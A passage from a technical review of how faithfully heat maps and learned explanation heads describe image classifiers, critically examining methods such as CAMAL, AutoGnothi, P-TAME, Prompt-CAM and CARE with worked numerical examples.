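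When pixels are removed, a classifier's confidence can fall because those pixels carried evidence or because the image no longer resembles the training images. Retraining-based tests separate these causes. One such test hides the pixels that a map ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Since the new classifier has been trained on images with hidden pixels, a large fall in accuracy means that those pixels carried information that the rest of the image lacks.

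But the map was meant to explain the original classifier, not the retrained one. If the tag and the horse's head always carry the same signal, a retrained classifier can learn to use the head and lose no accuracy when the tag is hidden. The tag would then appear unimportant in the test, even if the original classifier relied on nothing else. The shape of the holes can also reveal the label, as with the selectors that encoded digits in their choice of pixels. In the brain scans, a hole covering the tumour would still show its position and size. Wallis and Buvat's result has a similar limit, since it establishes that the surroundings contain enough information for a diagnosis, but not that Akter and colleagues' networks used it.

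One compromise, used by Wilfling and colleagues, is to hide random parts of the images while training the original classifier. However, holes shaped by a heat map may still differ from random ones.

### Guiding a network to the wrong regions

Another useful control is to train with a loss that directs the network to irrelevant regions. If the results improve just as much, directing it to the right regions did not cause the improvement. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, on visual question answering, in which a network answers written questions about pictures.

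Such networks often ignore the picture. If "no" is the usual answer to yes-or-no questions in training, the network learns to answer "no". Researchers test for this with VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on it by using regions of the picture that people marked as relevant. Both compute how sensitive the answer is to each region. HINT trains the network to rank regions as people do, while SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one.

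Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human scores reversed, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant, and again with random scores. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test questions, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used for guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (same network without guidance) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
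| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, new in every pass over the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of regions made no significant difference. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss works by weakening the network's reliance on the usual answers. With HINT and relevant regions, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. Nearly all the improvement on test questions came from yes-or-no questions, where the usual answer switched from "no" in training to "yes" in testing. On a dataset without such a switch, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. The researchers then replaced the guidance with a loss that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. Applying this loss to 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%.

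Guiding the network with relevant regions improved its focus slightly compared with the other versions. But when HINT's network answered correctly, the region that most affected its answer was among the three most relevant only 30% of the time. For SCR, the figure was 20%.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such tests are unfair to guidance. These networks receive a list of objects from a separate detector instead of the picture itself, and the detector often misses or misidentifies what the question is about. On another dataset, only about a quarter of the test questions came with all the relevant objects. Reich and Schultz added the missing objects during training and tested on questions with complete inputs. On the test with unusual answer frequencies, accuracy was 62.5% without guidance and between 64.2% and 68.8%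 with four guidance methods.

The accuracy of the guidance also mattered. Relevant objects are usually marked by position alone, and more than half the objects marked this way are irrelevant. Checking the objects' identity as well raised the best method's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.8%. So guidance towards the right objects can help when the network's input includes them. This doesn't support the original claims about HINT and SCR, whose gains on VQA-CP were just as large with the wrong regions.

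### CAMAL: training with outlines of the object

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, report that regularisation improves both localisation and faithfulness. Their loss uses segmentation masks, which mark every pixel that belongs to the object. It compares the average Grad-CAM value inside the mask, $\alpha$, with the average outside it, $\beta$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha)$$

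The experiments used six networks, including vision transformers, trained on breast ultrasound images, pets and flowers. Localisation was measured by overlap, the area shared by the thresholded heat map and the mask as a percentage of the area covered by either. Across the 18 combinations of network and dataset, overlap rose from between 2% and 14% with ordinary training to between 34% and 81% with CAMAL.

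Faithfulness improved much less. The paper's headline gain of over 35% is relative to networks guided by CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text that often suggested the wrong regions. Compared with ordinary training, CAMAL lowered the deletion score by 13.6% and raised the insertion score by 6.4%. The two comparisons imply that CLIP's guidance made both scores considerably worse than no guidance, which makes the headline gain look larger.

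An improvement in both scores across so many networks is still better evidence than the brain-scan study had for its loss. A general drop in confidence can't explain it, since insertion improved too. But Hundal and colleagues used a single fill-in value, zero, and only one test image per class in each of ten trials, so each ultrasound trial used three images. Part of the gain may also come from a change in the classifier rather than the map, as with IA-ViT's regulariser. Removing pixels in the same order for both classifiers, for example starting inside the mask, would help to separate the two effects.

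CAMAL's accuracy results are similar to those of Shrestha and colleagues. CAMAL was more accurate than ordinary training in most of the 18 combinations, but the networks trained with CLIP's poor guidance were about as accurate as CAMAL's. Good regions improved the maps, but apparently weren't necessary for the gain in accuracy.

### Training on the effects of hiding regions

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, share the doubts about Grad-CAM. They argue that making an unfaithful map consistent doesn't make the classifier's decisions consistent, so they replace Grad-CAM with a search that measures the effect of showing and hiding parts of the picture.

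The search divides the picture into 16 regions and starts from a black image. At each step, it adds the region that most increases the sum of three scores. The first is the classifier's probability for its predicted class given only the chosen regions. The second is high when removing those regions from the full picture lowers that probability. The third measures how confident the classifier is overall. The search stops once the chosen regions alone give a probability of 0.7.

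The system then flips or otherwise transforms the picture and trains the classifier so that the same search would choose the corresponding regions in the same order. A further term applies to the final set of regions, $S_k$:

$$L_{\text{stop}} = \max\big(0,\ 0.7 - p(S_k) + \delta\big)$$

where $p(S_k)$ is the probability that the classifier gives the class from those regions alone, and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The table gives results for a ViT-B/16 on 100 ImageNet classes.

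| Training | Accuracy (%) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.60 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| Contrastive loss of Pillai and colleagues | 92.60 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Search-based loss | 93.32 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

These gains are far larger than CAMAL's, but the insertion score here is the area under the curve of $p(S_k)$ as the same search adds regions to a black image, and the training loss raises that quantity. The deletion score comes from the probability after removing the chosen regions, which is also part of the total used in training. The comparison therefore favours the search-based loss, especially over the contrastive loss, which Jiao and colleagues trained on gradient-based maps and then scored with the search.

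The result is still informative despite the overlap between training and testing. The chosen regions strongly affect the trained classifier when the rest of the picture is black, and because training included such pictures, the test pictures are closer to its training data than in most deletion tests. The gain wasn't automatic, since three of the seven possible combinations of the three scores produced lower insertion scores than ordinary training. The improvement could come from a better map or from a classifier that has become good at recognising objects in mostly black pictures, and the figures don't distinguish the two.

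Jiao and colleagues report one check with a heat-map method that the training didn't use, Grad-ECLIP, but it measures localisation rather than faithfulness. On the ViT-B/16, the pointing-game score fell from 0.866 to 0.864, while the share of the map on the object rose from 0.740 to 0.750. The paper gives three different figures for the average area of what seems to be the same network's maps (24%, 31% and 37%), so its details need checking. Insertion and deletion tests with Grad-ECLIP maps and blurred rather than black pixels would better show how far the gain in faithfulness extends beyond the training procedure.

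## Explanation heads trained on measured importance scores

Jiao and colleagues trained a classifier using the measured effects of showing and hiding regions. The same kind of measurement can instead train an explanation head to predict an importance score for each patch, usually a Shapley value. Because this score has its own definition, researchers can calculate the error in the head's predictions without comparing attention maps or class predictions.

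### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised this value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In a classifier, the players are the patches, and the winnings $v(S)$ are the probability of a class when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of patch $i$ is its average effect when it joins the patches already visible:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

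Here $d$ is the number of patches, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out patch $i$. With two patches, the formula for the source tag averages the effect of adding it to an empty picture and the effect of adding it to a picture that already shows the horse's head. The table gives the probability of "horse" and the resulting values for three classifiers.

| Classifier | Nothing visible | Tag only | Head only | Both | Shapley value of tag | Shapley value of head |
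|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds evidence from both | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Needs either one | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Uses only the tag | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The values in each row add up to 0.8, the difference between the classifier's outputs on the full and the empty picture. Patches with the same effect get the same value, and a patch that never changes the output gets zero. If a classifier's output is the sum of two other classifiers' outputs, its values are the sums of theirs. The Shapley value is the only score with all four properties.

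It also distinguishes two heads that have the same outputs and attention maps but use different patches. In the earlier example, the two patches have values of 0.482 and 0 for the classifier head, and 0 and 0.482 for the explanation head. Training the explanation head on the classifier head's values would therefore correct a fault that distillation and attention matching can't detect.

The values still depend on what replaces a hidden patch, as insertion and deletion scores do. A picture with 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ possible sets of visible patches, so nobody can calculate the values exactly for a vision transformer.

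### AutoGnothi: a side network on a frozen classifier

*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) describes AutoGnothi, which learns to estimate Shapley values in a single pass. It adapts ViT-Shapley, an earlier method by Covert, Kim and Lee that trains a separate, full-sized transformer as the explainer. AutoGnothi instead keeps the classifier frozen and attaches a narrow side network. Each block of the side network takes the output of the corresponding classifier block, shrunk from 768 numbers per patch to 96 in the main version. A few more layers turn the result into one score per patch and class. No gradient reaches the classifier, so its predictions stay the same.

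Training has two stages. A classifier trained on complete pictures may respond strangely to missing patches, so the researchers first train a surrogate, a side network that learns to predict from partial pictures. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{surr}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,S}\big[\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\big)\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for the complete picture and $g(x_S)$ is the surrogate's output when only the patches in $S$ are visible. The researchers hide patches by blocking all attention to them, so the network never receives a black square.

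In the second stage, another side network learns the scores. For a random set of visible patches, their scores should add up to the change they cause in the surrogate's output $g$ for a class:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Big[\Big(g(x_S) - g(x_\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

A final correction makes the scores of all the patches add up to the difference in probability between the full and the empty picture. If the random sets follow a particular distribution that favours very small and very large sets, the exact Shapley values minimise this loss. In the second row of the table, for example, each patch alone raises the probability by 0.8, but the two scores must sum to 0.8, so the squared error is smallest when both are 0.4. The network can therefore learn the Shapley values without anyone calculating them first.

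### What the guarantee covers

The paper describes AutoGnothi's explanations as theoretically guaranteed. Its more useful theorem bounds the average distance between the learned scores and the exact values:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi_v\| \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(L_{\text{exp}} - L^\star_{\text{exp}})}$$

$H_{d-1}$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$, about 5.85 for 196 patches, and $L^\star_{\text{exp}}$ is the loss that the exact values would give. If training came within 0.001 of that loss, the average distance would be at most 0.108. This bound is nearly twice the Euclidean length of the vector of exact scores, which would be 0.057 if a total of 0.8 were spread evenly over the 196 patches. $L^\star_{\text{exp}}$ is also unknown in practice, because calculating it requires the exact values.

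A more serious limit is that these scores are Shapley values of the surrogate, not of the classifier. Suppose the classifier uses only the tag, and every horse photograph contains both the tag and a horse's head. When the surrogate receives only the horse's head, its training target is still the classifier's output for the whole photograph, "horse". The surrogate therefore learns to recognise horses by their heads as well. Its Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.4, like those in the table's second row, while the original classifier's are 0.8 and 0. The explanation head could learn the surrogate's scores perfectly and still assign half the importance to a patch that the classifier does not use.

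The surrogate can learn only cues that the frozen classifier's features contain, but if the backbone is pretrained, those features may contain many cues that the classifier head does not use.

The proof of another theorem, that the surrogate converges to the classifier, has two gaps. It assumes the loss is convex in the network's weights, which is generally false for neural networks, and it drops the loss that remains at the optimum. That loss can't be zero, because a surrogate that receives only one patch of sky can't reproduce the classifier's confident answer to the whole picture.

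### Results and cost

The main experiment used a ViT-B/16-sized classifier and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Measure | ViT-Shapley | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters in the explainer (millions) | 104.7 | 2.4 |
| Memory for training the explainer (MB) | 1,600 | 367 |
| Time for prediction and explanation (ms) | 94.9 | 52.9 |
| Insertion | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Deletion | 0.812 | 0.795 |

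AutoGnothi matches the larger explainer and takes a small fraction of the resources to train. Both are better than a random order of patches, which scores 0.958 on each measure. But the researchers computed these scores with the surrogate's probabilities, so the scores share the weakness of the training target. A map that credits the horse's head would score well even if the real classifier ignored the head.

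The surrogate may also explain an odd result for side networks of different sizes. *Gnothi Seauton* reports that very small side networks explain less well, and the insertion score does fall from 0.987 to 0.952 when the network is four times narrower. But the deletion score, where lower is better, improves far more, from 0.795 to 0.555. A smaller surrogate's confidence probably drops sooner as patches are removed, which would lower both scores regardless of the map's quality.

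The researchers also tried two designs closer to FLINT and IA-ViT. In one, they trained the classifier and the explanation head together. Accuracy fell by 4.0%, both explanation scores got worse, and the gradients of the two tasks often conflicted. The researchers add that if explanation training changes the classifier, it's unclear whether the explanation still describes the same model.

The other design kept the backbone frozen and trained only an explanation head on its final features. Its insertion score was 0.038 lower and its deletion score 0.141 higher, which is close to the deletion score of a random order. The researchers attribute this to the head having few trainable parameters. But the head has about 19 million, judging by the sizes of ViT-Shapley's networks, while AutoGnothi's side network has 2.4 million. A more likely reason is that the side network has access to every layer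 of the classifier.

### P-TAME: keeping the classifier's answer

Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025), in *P-TAME*, also train an explainer for a frozen classifier, but without defining what each score should be. Their explainer takes its features from a second frozen network, a small ResNet-18, and produces a map $E$ with values between 0 and 1 for each class. The training program multiplies the picture by the map for the classifier's predicted class $c$, then runs the classifier again on the result:

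$$L = -\lambda_1 \log p_c(x \odot E) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{variation}}$$

The first term rewards a masked picture that still gets the original answer. A map of all ones would achieve this by hiding nothing, so the area term penalises large maps. The variation term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring cells.

Because the loss uses the classifier's actual response, the explainer has to keep the tag if the classifier relies on nothing else. There is no surrogate that could learn to use the horse's head instead. But if either patch alone is enough, the map with the lowest loss keeps only one of them and doesn't show that the other would also have been enough. The classifier may also respond unusually to masked pictures, as in deletion tests.

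The results for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet fit this training goal. When the researchers kept only the 15% of pixels that each map ranked highest, the average drop in confidence was 62.7% for P-TAME, the smallest of eight methods. P-TAME did less well at ordering the pixels. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, the classifier kept its answer in 33.9% of cases (lower is better), averaged over several amounts of removal, compared with 27.7% for Grad-CAM and 24.7% for T-TAME, P-TAME's predecessor. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute this to the resolution of P-TAME's maps, which have 3,136 cells to rank, compared with 196 for the other two methods. The loss may also contribute, since it rewards keeping enough evidence but doesn't depend on how the map orders it.

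To check that P-TAME's maps depend on the classifier, the researchers also used a common test in which they randomised the weights of a ResNet-50 classifier layer by layer. The maps changed sharply. After training, though, P-TAME's map depends on the classifier only through the class it predicts. Unless the researchers retrained the explainer for each randomised network, the maps could have changed just because the randomised classifier predicted a different class.

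### One linear head for the class and the patches

AutoGnothi and P-TAME add a network to produce the explanation. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, add nothing. Their model is a version of CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with text such as "a photo of a cat". The text descriptions of the classes supply the weights $W$ of a single linear head, which stays fixed. Applied to the class token's final vector $u_0$, the head gives the class logits. Applied to the final vector $u_m$ of patch $m$, it gives that patch's score for every class:

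$$l = W^{\top}u_0, \qquad \tilde\phi_m = W^{\top}u_m$$

Using the same head doesn't by itself make the patch scores a good explanation. Before explanation training, their average rank correlation with estimated Shapley values was −0.145 over ten datasets, so they tended to rank the patches in the wrong order. Schaffer and colleagues found a similar reversal in CLIP models. In a CLIP model of the same size, patches on the object scored higher than the background in only 2.3% of pictures. They also prove that a toy transformer can classify optimally whether its patch scores are in the right direction or reversed.

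The patch scores therefore need their own loss. Yoshikawa and colleagues estimated Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, which runs a classifier on many altered copies of a picture, 500 in this case. They then trained the backbone with

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{CE}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{M}\,\big\|\text{Norm}(\tilde\phi) - \text{Norm}(\phi)\big\|^2$$

where $M = 49$ is the number of patches, $\phi$ contains the estimated values for the correct class, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. Norm subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. The second part of the loss then equals $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, so it rewards the right pattern and ignores the scale. With two patches, Shapley values of 0.6 and 0.2 become 1 and −1, and so do values of 0.8 and 0. The head can't learn from this loss that the second patch has no effect at all.

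Explanation training on each dataset raised the average rank correlation to 0.242 without lowering accuracy. This is still a low correlation, partly because the target scores are noisy. When the researchers repeated Kernel SHAP on the same model, the ten highest-scoring patches had an overlap of only 0.211 with the original ten, where 1 means identical. The target scores also come from a separate classifier trained only to classify, so even an explanation that matched them perfectly would, strictly, describe that classifier.

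### Do the two tasks use the same attention heads?

The class prediction and the patch scores come from different tokens, so the backbone could compute them by separate routes. In an appendix, Yoshikawa and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each task depends on each of the backbone's attention heads. For one head, let $z$ be its output at one token of one picture. Its importance for a loss $L$ is the average of

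$$\big|\,z\cdot\nabla_z L\,\big|$$

over all tokens and 256 pictures. This estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output at that token became zero. The smaller model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so the calculation gives 144 numbers for the classification loss and 144 for the explanation loss. The overlap is the correlation between these two lists.

| Overlap | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
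|---|---|---|
| Classification training only | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Classification and explanation training | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Range over ten datasets, with both kinds of training | 0.22 to 0.75 | 0.83 to 0.96 |

The researchers also calculated the overlap within each layer. In the smaller model, it was between 0.90 and 0.98 in the first six layers and fell to 0.43 in the last. In the larger model, it stayed above 0.97 for the first nine of 24 layers and was 0.43 and 0.49 in the last two. So the two tasks share most of their processing in the early layers and much less in the last ones. The larger model's overall overlap may be higher because its explanation targets came from Grad-CAM, which already uses the classifier's gradients.

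This is good evidence that the two routes are not entirely separate. It is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, as the table's first row shows. The model trained only to classify had no statistically detectable difference in overlap from the self-explaining model, yet its patch scores ran in the wrong direction. Overlap therefore can't be what makes an explanation right.

We should also expect high overlap in the early layers, since every output of the network depends on them. As with FLINT's shared layers, the layers after them could still use different evidence for each task. The measure ignores direction, so a head counts as shared even if it carries different information for the two tasks. Repeating the calculation with an unrelated task would show how much overlap there is even between unrelated outputs.

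### Testing the scores on the model's own predictions

Yoshikawa and colleagues mainly aim to give other classifiers the ability to explain their predictions without further training. They take the weights of an ImageNet classifier trained to both classify and explain, and subtract the weights of one trained only to classify. They multiply this difference, called the explainability vector, by 0.7 and add it to the weights of a CLIP classifier for another dataset. The slow part is done only once and takes about 100 hours on one graphics processor. After that, a prediction with its explanation takes about 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 257 for Kernel SHAP.

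The researchers tested faithfulness on these modified classifiers. On ten datasets, they hid patches in order of their scores and recorded the classifier's confidence, using four measures related to insertion and deletion. The patch scores beat a random order in all 40 comparisons and matched or beat Kernel SHAP, applied to the same modified classifier, in 36. On traffic signs, hiding the highest-scoring patches lowered the confidence by 0.893 on average, compared with 0.798 for Kernel SHAP's ranking and 0.287 for a random one.

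These tests use the right model and the right output, so they are more direct than any in the FLINT or IA-ViT papers. However, they cover only pictures that the classifier got right, and Kernel SHAP with 500 samples is a noisy baseline. The published figures also include Kernel SHAP scores from the original classifier, before the researchers added the vector. These did better than the modified classifier's own Kernel SHAP scores in 22 of the 40 comparisons. The two classifiers are closely related, so their explanations should be similar, but the test evidently can't distinguish an explanation of one from an explanation of the other.

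The researchers replaced the explainability vector with other vectors to check whether it caused the improvement. The table gives averages over ten datasets. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring patch also scores highest in the Kernel SHAP target (chance is 0.020).

| Vector added | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Same top patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | −0.147 | 0.009 |
| Random, same length | 0.909 | −0.144 | 0.010 |
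| Explainability vector, first six layers only | 0.912 | −0.147 | 0.009 |
| Explainability vector, last six layers only | 0.913 | 0.148 | 0.109 |
| Trained on maps from the wrong pictures | 0.909 | 0.190 | 0.079 |
| Full explainability vector | 0.911 | 0.204 | 0.132 |

The last six layers produce most of the effect. This result comes from changing the network, so it's stronger evidence than the overlap figures that the explanation depends mainly on the later layers, where the two tasks separate.

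Training the vector on the wrong maps gave a more worrying result. The researchers shuffled the Kernel SHAP maps among the ImageNet pictures, so that each map was unrelated to its picture. The vector still achieved 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the top patch. Much of what the head learns is therefore a general pattern across pictures, perhaps including a tendency to score central patches highly. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that people could trust plausible maps too much. They didn't run the faithfulness tests on the shuffled version, which would be a much harder baseline to beat than a random order.

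A test with composite pictures shows that a general habit can't be the whole explanation. Each picture contained a handwritten digit and an item of clothing at random positions. The researchers trained one classifier to name the digit and another to name the clothing, then added the same explainability vector to both. The clothing classifier put 91.6% of its highest-scoring patches on the clothing (22.2% expected by chance), and the digit classifier put 56.8% on the digit (15.2% by chance). Without the vector, the shares were 4.6% for the clothing classifier and 1.0% for the digit classifier. Since both classifiers received identical pictures, the difference between their maps must come from the classifiers. But the digit classifier also put 42.5% of its highest-scoring patches on the clothing. Covering the clothing and checking whether the digit prediction changes would show whether the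 clothing really affects the classifier or those scores are wrong.

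## CARE: letting the explaining branch make the prediction

AutoGnothi's scores can be wrong about the classifier because they describe a surrogate instead of the network that makes the prediction. In CARE, which Wen and colleagues built, the student branch makes the final prediction, and its attention maps serve as the explanation. The student learns from a teacher branch that is harder to interpret, which the researchers remove after training. FLINT's designers had suggested letting their explanation head make the prediction, but without a teacher for it to copy.

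### Prompt-CAM: one token per class

CARE's student is based on Prompt-CAM, which Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPT-CAM*, designed for telling apart similar categories such as bird species. An ordinary vision transformer has a single class token. Prompt-CAM adds a learned token for every class to the input of the last layer, so a classifier for 200 species has 200 of them. Each attends to the patches in its own way, and a single learned vector $w$ turns its final state $z_c$ into the logit for its class:

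$$s_c = w^{\top} z_c$$

Training keeps the backbone frozen and adjusts only $w$, the class tokens, and extra tokens in the earlier layers, which adapt the backbone's features to the task. The explanation for a class is its token's attention to the patches, with one map for each of the last layer's twelve attention heads.

The important choice is that all classes share $w$. Take a simplified layer with one attention head, where $v_j$ is the value vector of patch $j$. An ordinary classifier has one set of attention weights and a separate scoring vector $w_c$ for each class, whereas Prompt-CAM has separate attention weights and one scoring vector:

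$$\text{ordinary: } s_c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, w_c^{\top} v_j \qquad\qquad \text{Prompt-CAM: } s_c = \sum_j \alpha_j^{c}\, w^{\top} v_j$$

If the backbone puts the same summary of the whole image into every patch, an ordinary classifier can read the class from that summary whatever its attention weights are. Chowdhury and colleagues call this a "detour". In Prompt-CAM, such a summary would give every class the same score, so the model can separate the classes only if their tokens attend to different patches.

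This argument is weaker for a real transformer layer, which also adds each token's own vector to the attention output and passes the sum through a small nonlinear network. Suppose the horse token is 1, the cow token is −1, and every patch contains 1 in horse photographs and −1 in cow photographs. Whatever the attention weights are, the sums for the horse and cow tokens are 2 and 0 in a horse photograph, and 0 and −2 in a cow photograph. If the nonlinear network computes the absolute value, the right class always gets the higher score, whatever the attention maps show. Prompt-CAM's nonlinear network is frozen, so training can't adapt it for this purpose, but training could still adjust the tokens to exploit whatever the network already computes.

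There is some evidence that the attention matters in practice. To choose which maps to display, Chowdhury and colleagues replace the heads' attention with equal weights on all patches, one head at a time, each time choosing the head whose replacement lowers the correct class's score least, until the prediction changes. The supplement to *PROMPT-CAM* (2025) reports that about four of the twelve heads are critical for most bird species. In another test, the researchers edited the red patch out of a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, and the prediction changed to bronzed cowbird. This is the right kind of test, but it used only one picture.

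### CARE's five losses

Prompt-CAM's student bases its decision only on the backbone's final layer, and Wen and colleagues suspected that it was missing useful detail from earlier layers. Their teacher takes features from the 5th, 9th and 12th layers of a frozen DINOv2 backbone. In each of these layers, eight learned queries collect information from the patches by attention. The teacher averages the queries' outputs within each layer, combines the three averages in a small network and predicts the class with a linear layer. The teacher has about 23 million of the 25 million parameters that CARE trains.

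The total loss, with the weights from the main experiments, is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{aux}} + L_{\text{KD}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{div}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{sp}}$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ and $L_{\text{aux}}$ are the cross-entropy losses of the student and the teacher against the true labels. $L_{\text{KD}}$ is the distillation loss, with a stop-gradient on the teacher's logits.

Before comparing the teacher's logits with the student's, CARE subtracts each set's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Teacher logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do student logits of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The distillation loss is therefore zero, even though the teacher gives the first class a probability of 0.87 and the student gives it 0.40. The student only has to match the relative pattern of the teacher's logits, and it learns how confident to be from the labels.

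The last two losses apply to the student's attention maps for the correct class. The diversity penalty is the average cosine similarity between the maps of different attention heads:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r\neq r'} \cos\big(\alpha^{y,r}, \alpha^{y,r'}\big)$$

where $R$ is the number of heads and $y$ the correct class. Two heads that both put all their weight on the beak have a similarity of 1, while one on the beak and one on the wing have a similarity of 0. The sparsity penalty takes the four heads with the highest single weights and averages their entropy, divided by its maximum. It is 0 for a map on one patch and 1 for an even spread. The earlier weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 give 0.76.

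The two penalties reward maps that are compact and different from each other, which also makes the maps easier to read. Neither penalty measures whether a map is right. But the maps help produce the prediction, so a penalty that moves attention away from useful patches can raise the cross-entropy. In IA-ViT, by contrast, the explanation head's map could change without affecting the classifier head's answer.

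### Accuracy

The main tests use CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Prompt-CAM identified 74.1% of the test birds correctly. Adding distillation alone raised this to 78.3%, adding the two attention penalties alone lowered it to 73.4%, and adding distillation and the penalties together raised it to 78.5%.

Most of the accuracy gain comes from distillation. The penalties add 0.2 points, or about 12 test pictures, and the paper gives a single figure for each setting, though Wen and colleagues describe the penalties as complementary to distillation. Small changes to the teacher mattered more. Accuracy was 77.1% with 4 queries per layer instead of 8, and 76.7% with 16. Other choices of layers gave 76.6% to 77.1%. The researchers compared these settings on CUB and mention no separate validation set, so 78.5% may be slightly optimistic.

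An ordinary linear classifier on the same frozen backbone reached 89.6%. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracies, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Linear classifier | Prompt-CAM | CARE | Share of the gap closed by CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 89.6 | 74.1 | 78.5 | 28 |
| Dogs | 87.3 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 10 |
| Pets | 96.2 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 26 |
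| Cars | 88.2 | 84.3 | 87.1 | 72 |

Predicting through the explaining branch lowers accuracy by about one point on cars and 11 points on birds, where CARE makes twice as many mistakes as the linear classifier. Wen and colleagues don't report the teacher's accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the student failed to match the teacher or the teacher was also well below 89.6%.

Chowdhury and colleagues expected a loss of this kind. They argue that a model suited to such analysis must have limited capacity, which will "unavoidably hurt its classification accuracy". In their examples, Prompt-CAM fails when the distinguishing trait is barely visible, such as a grosbeak's red breast in a badly posed photograph, while the linear classifier succeeds by using body shape and background. If much of the linear classifier's lead comes from backgrounds, the lead should shrink for birds in unusual surroundings,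 and losing it would matter little. Body shape, however, is good evidence, and neither paper reports a test that separates its contribution from that of the background.

The choice of backbone can matter more than distillation. With BioCLIP, a model pretrained on pictures of living things, Prompt-CAM reached 84.0% on CUB without a teacher. It did worse on dogs, at 73.1%. The supplement doesn't report a linear classifier's accuracy on BioCLIP, so we don't know how much accuracy the design loses with that backbone.

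### Insertion and deletion scores

On CUB, CARE's maps have an insertion score of 0.86 and a deletion score of 0.16. The best post-hoc scores on the linear classifier are 0.77 for insertion, from Layer-CAM, and 0.17 for deletion, from Grad-CAM. As with IA-ViT, the scores come from different classifiers as well as different maps.

Prompt-CAM is a closer comparison. CARE's insertion score is higher on all three datasets, including pets (0.86 against 0.79) and dogs (0.83 against 0.68). Its deletion score is slightly better on pets (0.39 against 0.40) and dogs (0.29 against 0.31) but slightly worse on CUB. A classifier that is more confident throughout the test would have a higher insertion score and a worse deletion score, which is the pattern on CUB. Greater confidence can't fully explain the results on pets and dogs, where the deletion score improved. Dividing each curve by the classifier's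 confidence on the full picture would remove some of the effect of confidence.

Wen and colleagues also varied the weight of the distillation loss. Accuracy on CUB peaked at a weight of 1, but the insertion and deletion scores barely changed. In IA-ViT, by contrast, removing distillation roughly halved the difference between the two scores. This makes sense because CARE's faithfulness doesn't depend on copying. A student that copies its teacher badly predicts less accurately, but its maps still come from the branch that makes the predictions. The difficulties that Stanton and colleagues found in distillation therefore lower CARE's accuracy but not its faithfulness. CARE's higher insertion scores may come mostly from the attention penalties, since the version with penalties and no teacher also had a higher insertion score than Prompt-CAM on CUB.

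### What the maps can still get wrong

A map from the branch that makes the prediction can still misstate what each patch contributed, because the attention weight is only one factor in the contribution. Attention weights were misleading in text classifiers for the same reason. In the simplified layer, patch $j$ adds $\alpha_j^{c}\,w^{\top}v_j$ to the score of class $c$. The table gives an example for a horse photograph with three patches.

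| Patch | $w^{\top}v_j$ | Horse token's weight | Cow token's weight | Added to horse score | Added to cow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Horse's head | 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Sky | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are 3.0 for horse and 1.4 for cow. The horse map is brightest on the tag, but the tag adds the same amount to both scores, so the whole difference comes from the horse's head. Removing the tag from the attention layer and scaling up the remaining weights proportionally to sum to one changes the scores to 6.0 and 2.0. The probability of "horse" then rises from 0.83 to 0.98, so the classifier becomes more confident without the most highlighted patch.

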